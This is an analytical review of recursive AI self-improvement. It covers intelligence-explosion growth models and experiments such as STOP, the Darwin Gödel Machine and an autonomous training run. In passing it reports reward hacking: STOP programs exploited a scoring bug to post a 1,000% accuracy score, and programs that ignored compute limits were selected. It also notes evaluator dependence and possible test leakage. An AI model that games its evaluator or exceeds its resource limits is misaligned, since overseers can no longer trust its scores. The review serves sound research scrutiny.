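In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, only about a third of a doubling. A bigger problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the most recent part of the curve is uncertain. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark.

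An increasing rescaling of I with no upper limit can change the shape of the growth curve, but it can't remove a finite-time singularity. If I = 1/(1 − t), then ln I is only 2.3 at t = 0.9 and 4.6 at t = 0.99, but it still goes to infinity as t approaches 1. I passes every level before t = 1, so any such rescaling of I does too.

A scale with an upper limit can remove the singularity. When I becomes infinite at t = 1, I/(1 + I) only reaches 1. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence also has an upper limit of 1. Ord gives the example of a system that makes mistakes less and less often. If its average number of tasks per mistake is 1/(1 − t), that number becomes infinite at t = 1, while its success rate rises from 90% at t = 0.9 to 100% at t = 1. The infinite value means only that the system has become perfect at those tasks, which is not impossible.

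The exponent p isn't robust in the same way. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating it from data, as the percentage by which growth speeds up when I rises by 1%. Adding a constant to I can change this percentage, although they claim it doesn't. If dI/dt = I², the percentage is always 2. If we measure the same system with J = I + 1, then dJ/dt = (J − 1)², and the percentage for J is 4 when I = 1. Both scales still have a singularity at t = 1, but a measured exponent means little until someone has justified the scale, including its zero point.

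One way to fix the scale is to measure something with a direct role in the feedback loop. In the toy model, I is the rate of research, so a value of 2 means research goes twice as fast. Several recent models use the efficiency of AI software, because doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Ord notes that such models describe an explosion in efficiency, or in labour, rather than in intelligence.

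### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

The example begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Doubling its efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and 1.125 months, and progress speeds up, with a singularity after eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more, because the number of researchers doubles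 each time.

Eth and Davidson express this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the singularity comes after about 81 days. This is the toy model with I = R^r, which gives the first equation with p = 2 − 1/r, apart from a constant factor.

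Growth can be fast at first even if it later fizzles out. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

To estimate r, one can divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson report Epoch's central estimates for several fields:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
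| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

The uncertainty is large. For image recognition, the estimate runs from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. Eth and Davidson raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4, to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after a model's main training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power kept growing for past researchers but would not in their scenario. These adjustments are mostly judgement, and the final range allows either a fizzle or an explosion.

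Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer central estimates of r, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9, from three areas of AI research. Eth and Davidson are among the paper's authors, so it isn't an independent check. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

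But r can't stay there forever. Eth and Davidson accept that it must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of its hardware, though they see no reason why those limits should lie just above human ability. Full automation is also a strong assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology lets AI systems do more research with each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that need people. If that share stopped shrinking, cheaper AI labour would eventually add little, because the speed at which people did the remaining tasks would limit progress.

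### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Even a huge number of AI researchers might run out of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this limit in the equation

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of algorithms, K is the computing power available for research, and L is research labour, which grows with A once AI systems can replace human researchers. The constant θ sets the overall speed. φ determines whether better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way.

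F combines computing power, K, and labour, L, and depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight in F. If L rises to a million while K stays fixed, F rises to only about 2 when σ is 1/2, but to about 250,000 when σ is 2. With the lower σ, nearly all the extra researchers are waiting for experiments, whereas with the higher σ they can make up for the missing experiments, for example by designing better ones.

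With K fixed, Whitfill and Wu find these conditions for explosive growth:

- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must be above 1. This is Eth and Davidson's condition that r is above 1, in another form.
- If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must be above 1, where γ is the weight of computing power in F.
- If σ is below 1, φ must be above 1. Human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

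The estimates of σ use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The first specification, which uses raw computing power, gives σ = 2.58, which implies that computing power and researchers are good substitutes.

The second specification replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. Data from the same companies and years therefore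 support opposite answers, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

Both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

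The first estimate also depends on how the paper calculates the price of computing. One alternative reduces σ to 0.89. The paper calls this qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold of 1 in the paper's own theorem. With a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could easily be 1. The distinction also matters less than the theorem suggests. With σ = 0.89 and equal weights, there would be no singularity, but there could still be a very large acceleration, because extra labour could increase F about 270-fold before the limit on computing power stopped it.

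The disagreement partly depends on what small experiments can show. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve training and research computing in the same proportion, so the largest models grow too and the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't increase. Small experiments avoid this problem if researchers can extrapolate from them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But extrapolation changes Whitfill and Wu's conditions only if AI researchers keep getting better at it.

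Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on computing power mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiments as one possible bottleneck, along with human labour and the computing power needed to train new models and to run AI researchers.

### Generation time

In all the differential equations so far, a gain in capability starts to speed up research immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test an improved system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

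The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky uses as an example, shows how much the length of a generation can matter. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,155 generations. This took two minutes because some of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. Without that delay, the same number of generations would have taken a tenth of a second.

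Ord includes generation time by replacing continuous growth with separate steps. Suppose each generation adds I² to I, as in the equation with p = 2. Starting from 1, I goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over three million. This growth is much faster than exponential, but it reaches a singularity only if infinitely many generations happen in a finite time. If every generation takes six months, I is finite at every date.

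His theorem states two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a singularity:

1. The generation times must shrink so quickly that their total is finite.
2. The gains from all the generations must add up to infinity.

In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, computing speed grows without limit in a finite time. The first doubling takes two years, and then AI researchers who run on those computers take over the work. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. If the generation times are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity however much each generation adds.

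Growth toward a singularity in this sense can be slow for a long time. In one of Ord's examples, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to I. The singularity comes at about t = 100.6, but one unit of time earlier, after about 10²⁰⁰ generations, I has gained only about 461.

Generation times probably can't shrink to zero. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that training could become faster. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut its training runs to a third of their length and still have a tenfold gain left for larger models. Ord accepts that large reductions are possible but expects each kind of loop to reach some minimum. An AI system can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but those improvements would probably run out if the model itself never changed.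 A laboratory runs fast and slow loops at the same time, so it may not have one clear generation time to put into the equation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole development process, with a delay before an improvement increases research capability.

If each generation multiplies I by a constant factor, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. It starts out exponential, at the speed of human research, then becomes faster than exponential as AI shortens the generation time. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as I approaches some limit.

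This makes data on current growth hard to interpret. A measure that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on would rise about 310-fold in a year. It would never become infinite at a definite date, however long the pattern continued, but many people would suspect a singularity after the first three months. Whether there is a singularity depends on returns and generation times at levels no system has reached, so no finite set of measurements can settle the question without an assumption about the form of the equation.

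Progress could be fast even without a singularity. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

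## Testing whether self-improvement occurs

Growth models assume a loop in which better AI systems speed up the work of improving AI. Experiments can test whether such a loop exists, and since 2023 researchers have built and measured several small ones. Their papers usually report higher scores, but scores can rise for reasons unrelated to self-improvement.

### What a demonstration needs

The score has to come from an evaluator that the system can't influence. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, because something has to determine which version is better. A system that can influence the evaluator can raise its score without getting better at anything, even by accident. In one experiment in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), a generated program scored over 1,000% for accuracy because it returned its predictions in an array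 of an unexpected shape and the scoring code miscounted them. When the researchers didn't enforce limits on computing, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the search kept those programs.

The final test also needs tasks that were not used to choose the best version. Suppose a system produces 80 versions of itself, none better than the original, and tests each on 60 tasks. If every version can solve 40% of such tasks on average, the highest score will typically be about 55% by luck alone. On new tasks, the version with that score would solve about 40%.

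Even a real gain may not come from self-modification. A program that makes 80 attempts and keeps the best one will often find an improvement, even if the program never changes. The natural control is a second run with the same number of attempts and the same budget, in which the original version makes every change. Only the difference between the two runs can be attributed to self-modification.

To show recursion, an experiment also has to compare how well early and late versions improve programs. This requires many tests, because each attempt at improvement produces a new program that has to be tested too.

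### STOP

STOP begins with a short program called the seed improver. It prompts GPT-4 to improve some code, given a description of how the code will be scored, and returns the highest-scoring version. The seed improver is itself code, so it can also revise itself. The resulting improver then revises itself, and so on for a fixed number of rounds.

STOP scores an improver by the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. STOP therefore directly measures the ability to improve programs, which most later experiments don't do.

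In the main task, a program sees strings of ten bits. Each has a label that shows whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even, but a few labels are wrong. The program has to predict the correct labels for new strings. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score on 50 unseen instances rose during the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver from the fourth round and tried it on five other tasks without changing it further:

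| Task | Seed improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Odd-or-even task without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String puzzle | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The later improver did better than the seed improver on all five other tasks, so its gains weren't limited to the original task. But the seed was a weak baseline. On the original task it scored about 61%, while a simple method that repeatedly revised its best solution scored 64% without any self-modification. Zelikman and colleagues also didn't compare the later improver with one that the seed had revised for the same number of rounds, so their results don't show how much the later rounds gained from the earlier ones.

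The result also depended on the language model. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell as the rounds went on, and only 3 of 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP isn't full RSI because it can't change the language model. They also warn that an improver that gets better at other tasks may not get better at improving itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then goes through 80 rounds:

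1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads a log of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The rule for picking parents favours agents with high scores and few working children. An agent with score s and n working children has the weight

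1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that scores 50% and has four working children has a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30% and has none has a weight of 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen as a parent. This helps because weaker agents sometimes lead to better ones. The best agent's lineage included two drops in score, and a version of the system that kept only the newest agent made little progress.

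Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran the control in which the original agent made every change:

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Best agent when the original made every change | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent when agents changed themselves | 50% | 38% |

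The agents gained 30 points on SWE-bench, but 19 of those didn't require self-modification. Letting the agents change themselves added the other 11, and it added 10 points on Polyglot. Without a control that excluded self-modification, a reader would probably have credited the whole gain to self-improvement.

The extra gain is probably not just luck. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a control result of 28% would be surprising if self-modification made no difference. But a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and a control run about $10,000. Spending more on the control runs might have narrowed the gap, although their gains had tapered off early.

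Some of the gain also came from selecting agents by their scores on a small set of tasks. The best agent scored 38% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the starting agent's score hardly changed. It is fairer to test an agent on a benchmark that wasn't used to develop it. The agent developed on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, and the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score from 20% to 24.5%. Both gains are evidence of broader coding ability.

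On SWE-bench, the prompt for o1 included the benchmark's private tests, so the answers could have leaked into an agent's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. The transfers are also evidence against leakage, because an agent that had only stored answers to SWE-bench would be unlikely to double the score on Polyglot.

The size of the improvement depended on the language model inside the agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the changes developed on SWE-bench raised the score on that benchmark from 19% to 59.5%, but those developed on Polyglot raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

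The evidence that later agents were better improvers is less direct. When agents changed themselves, 41 of the 80 new agents on SWE-bench (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the original agent made every change. However, the figure was also 32.5% when agents changed themselves but the system kept only the newest one, so self-modification alone didn't produce the increase. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mostly assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at modifying itself, because editing its own code is a coding task.

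The language models, the benchmarks, the rules for the archive and the method of choosing parents couldn't change. The agents improved their tools and working methods, for example by replacing part of a file instead of all of it, or by making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang and colleagues questioned the assumption that better coders are better self-improvers when they scored each agent by its own results and those of its descendants.

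Their measure is closer to what a test of recursion needs, but an agent may have successful descendants either because it is good at editing code or because its own code is a good starting point for others to edit. One way to separate these explanations would be to have several agents edit the same code. The control for the Darwin Gödel Machine partly did this by having the original agent edit its successors' code.

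Wang and colleagues compared three self-modifying systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench. All three started from an agent that solved 40% of the tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 50%. The top two differ by two tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. The difference in CPU time is clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine using 1,231.

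A longer run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the best agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, none of which the search had used. The starting agent solved 34.8% (about 72 tasks) and the best agent 40.1% (about 83). The gain was about 5 percentage points on the new tasks, compared with 8 on the tasks that guided the search.

SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6% of the new tasks with the same language model, about one task fewer than the best evolved agent. Wang and colleagues call their result "human-level", which is fair for this benchmark and this kind of agent. But every search they compared used self-modification, so the results show which search works better without measuring how much self-modification contributes. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language models' weights never changed.

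### Why the loops level off

Both machines keep whatever scores well on a fixed set of tests. In a July 2026 post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that this limits how far such systems can improve, because an agent improves only in ways the test can detect. In their own long runs with a fixed evaluator, progress stalled once the candidates were so strong that the scores no longer distinguished them.

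This can also happen before any agent gets a perfect score. If one agent solves 50% of tasks and another solves 52%, a researcher would need to test each on about 5,000 tasks for the difference to be twice its standard error. With only 60 tasks, the choice between them is mostly luck, so the search can miss an improvement that one of its agents has already made.

To get past this ceiling, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator improve too. For coding, the evaluator is an AI reviewer whose grades of the agents' changes supplement the results of ordinary tests. The reviewer stays fixed for a period while the agents improve. Then the system compares it with rival reviewers on examples with known answers. A rival replaces it only if a cautious estimate of the rival's accuracy is higher, and the system then deletes every score that depended on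 the old reviewer.

The known answers never change, so the standard can't drift far. If every reviewer's measured accuracy is within 3 points of its true accuracy on those examples, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the reviewer it replaces. The guarantee covers only what the examples measure. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed answers also limit the evaluator, because it can't easily learn to recognise qualities that the examples don't cover.

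They tested the method on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra with little thinking time ("low effort"). They then tested the best agents on held-out tasks at three levels of effort:

| Effort | Astra in a simple standard agent | Search with a fixed evaluator | Search with an evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
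| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The two methods found agents of similar quality with the same search budget. After that, the search with a fixed evaluator found no better agents, while the other search kept improving. This supports the view that the fixed evaluator had limited the search.

The advantage over the standard agent shrank as the model got more time to think. At low effort, the search with the evolving evaluator produced an agent 13 points better than the standard one. At high effort the lead was less than 3 points, and the agent from the other search did slightly worse than the standard one. Letting the unmodified model think longer achieved much of what these searches did. Agents modified themselves in both searches, so the experiment measures the value of a better evaluator rather than the value of self-modification.

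The case is weaker where there is no automatic test. In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers for AI reviewers to judge. The evolving evaluator raised the average acceptance rate from 21.8% to 40.5%, but one reviewer accepted 5% of the best agent's papers while another accepted 86%. No human reviewed the papers, so their quality is unclear. AI reviewers that the search hadn't corrected were also biased, accepting AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. In mathematics, a hand-built system earned full marks on 55% of proofs, compared with 48.3% for the best evolved system.

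Iacob and colleagues say in the post that their results are early and come from short runs. They expect the benefit of a changing evaluator to compound over longer runs, but they haven't yet tested this at scale.

### An autonomous training run

The systems described so far improve the software around a language model, while the Amazon system in *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights. AI agents carried out the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public NVIDIA competition in logical reasoning. Post-training is the extra training that develops particular abilities after a model's initial training.

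In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same code, which people had checked. One agent reran the standard method to show how much results varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes. Another agent, the "meta agent", used their results to rewrite the search policy, a document that set out what to try in the next round. Agents could also run an internal test without submitting anything to the competition.

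| Round | Internal test | Competition leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In the third, agents raised the internal score on equation puzzles, the model's most obvious weakness, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When agents gave these puzzles less weight in training, the internal score fell but the leaderboard score didn't. The meta agent then revised the policy for the fourth round to ask for changes that would raise the leaderboard score, even if they lowered the internal score.

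The final model scored 0.86 and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

People had written a set of rules that the meta agent couldn't change, and these already required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for gaps between the two scores. Shi and colleagues therefore seem a little generous in calling the change of policy a discovery because the system stopped relying on its own measure. The run does show that an AI agent could apply those rules, recognise a misleading measure, and redirect expensive research without help. It also shows why the outside evaluator matters, since a system with only the internal test would have counted the third round as its greatest success.

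The system saw its leaderboard scores after every round and used them to decide what to do next, so the leaderboard wasn't a true held-out test. The last gain was only 0.01, and Shi and colleagues ran the campaign once. They also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results to compare with those runs.

More importantly, the loop wasn't recursive in the usual sense. Every round started from the same base model, so the improved model never helped to train its successor. The agents kept no memories between rounds, and the policy was the only part of the research method that changed. Shi and colleagues didn't report a control with a fixed policy, which would have shown how much changing the policy helped.

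Other groups have since built similar systems. *AutoRL* (2026) describes one called EvoTrainer, which improves its training tools along with the model. In the reported setup, people still confirm when to start a training run and when to adopt a new version.

### Figures from AI companies

AI companies are running the largest experiment of this kind, but outsiders see only what the companies publish. Chen and colleagues point out that this hides the most advanced work. They therefore use Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote over 80% of merged code to frame their survey, not as evidence. The figure measures who wrote the code rather than how much faster research went.

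The share of programming that AI does can be very different from how much it speeds up research. Suppose programming takes up 40% of the time on a research project, and AI does 80% of the programming instantly. The project then takes 68% of its former time, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's essay says that AI is far along in carrying out research but that choosing which problems matter is still a bottleneck. If so, having AI write even more of the code would bring diminishing gains.

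Anthropic gave a broader measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic made the measurement itself and used its own models to rate the work, so the evaluator wasn't independent of the system under study. The increase is striking, but Claude's share of the work still doesn't measure how fast the research progresses.

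Anthropic's system card of the same month addressed speed more directly and found no sustained twofold acceleration. This finding is consistent with both of the other figures, as the programming example shows, and with a smaller acceleration, which could matter a good deal if it grew. Cunningham and co-authors likewise judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. That judgement is compatible with AI already making some research faster.

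None of these figures comes from a comparison with work done without the AI. A company could run such a comparison by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with the newest model, an older model or no model, and asking outside judges to assess the results. Repeating this with each generation would show whether new models speed up research more than their predecessors did. The company would still need to show that the extra speed, rather than more computing power or staff, had produced the next model sooner.

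### Which claims this evidence supports

The claim that an actual system can improve itself has the strongest experimental support of the five claims about RSI. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scores on outside benchmarks, performed better than a control without self-modification, and kept some of its gains on tasks it hadn't used to improve itself.

Some evidence also supports the claim that a system can improve its ability to improve. In STOP, a later improver was better than the seed improver at improving several kinds of program, using the same language model. But nobody has shown a long series in which each version is better than the last at producing its successor, and in most of the available evidence the gains level off.

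The experiments can't show that improvement continues without limit. They measure the speed of improvement only in particular setups, most of which kept the language model fixed, so they are also a poor basis for estimating the parameters in equations for the growth of AI research. Proofs such as Wang's, not experiments, support the claim about formal models.

The researchers got these results by running the systems and measuring them, which didn't require a theorem. Wang and colleagues do prove that their search method could imitate a Gödel machine if it used exact values for how well each agent's descendants would do, proofs took no resources, and only the final agent mattered. But the actual search used estimates of those values, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the gains on SWE-bench.

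The results also don't refute any of the theorems. Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove about its successors, and the Darwin Gödel Machine proved nothing about its successors. Without such proofs, it sometimes produced a worse agent. A Gödel machine with true axioms would rewrite itself only when the change was expected to help. The argument that a model can't improve by imitating its own output doesn't apply either, because these systems used outside tests to choose between versions.

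Mahoney's bound doesn't cover the Darwin Gödel Machine as it ran, because the machine used randomness and outside test results. Even a closed, deterministic version that contained the language models and the benchmark from the start could improve from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench while its complexity rose by only about 6 bits plus a constant.
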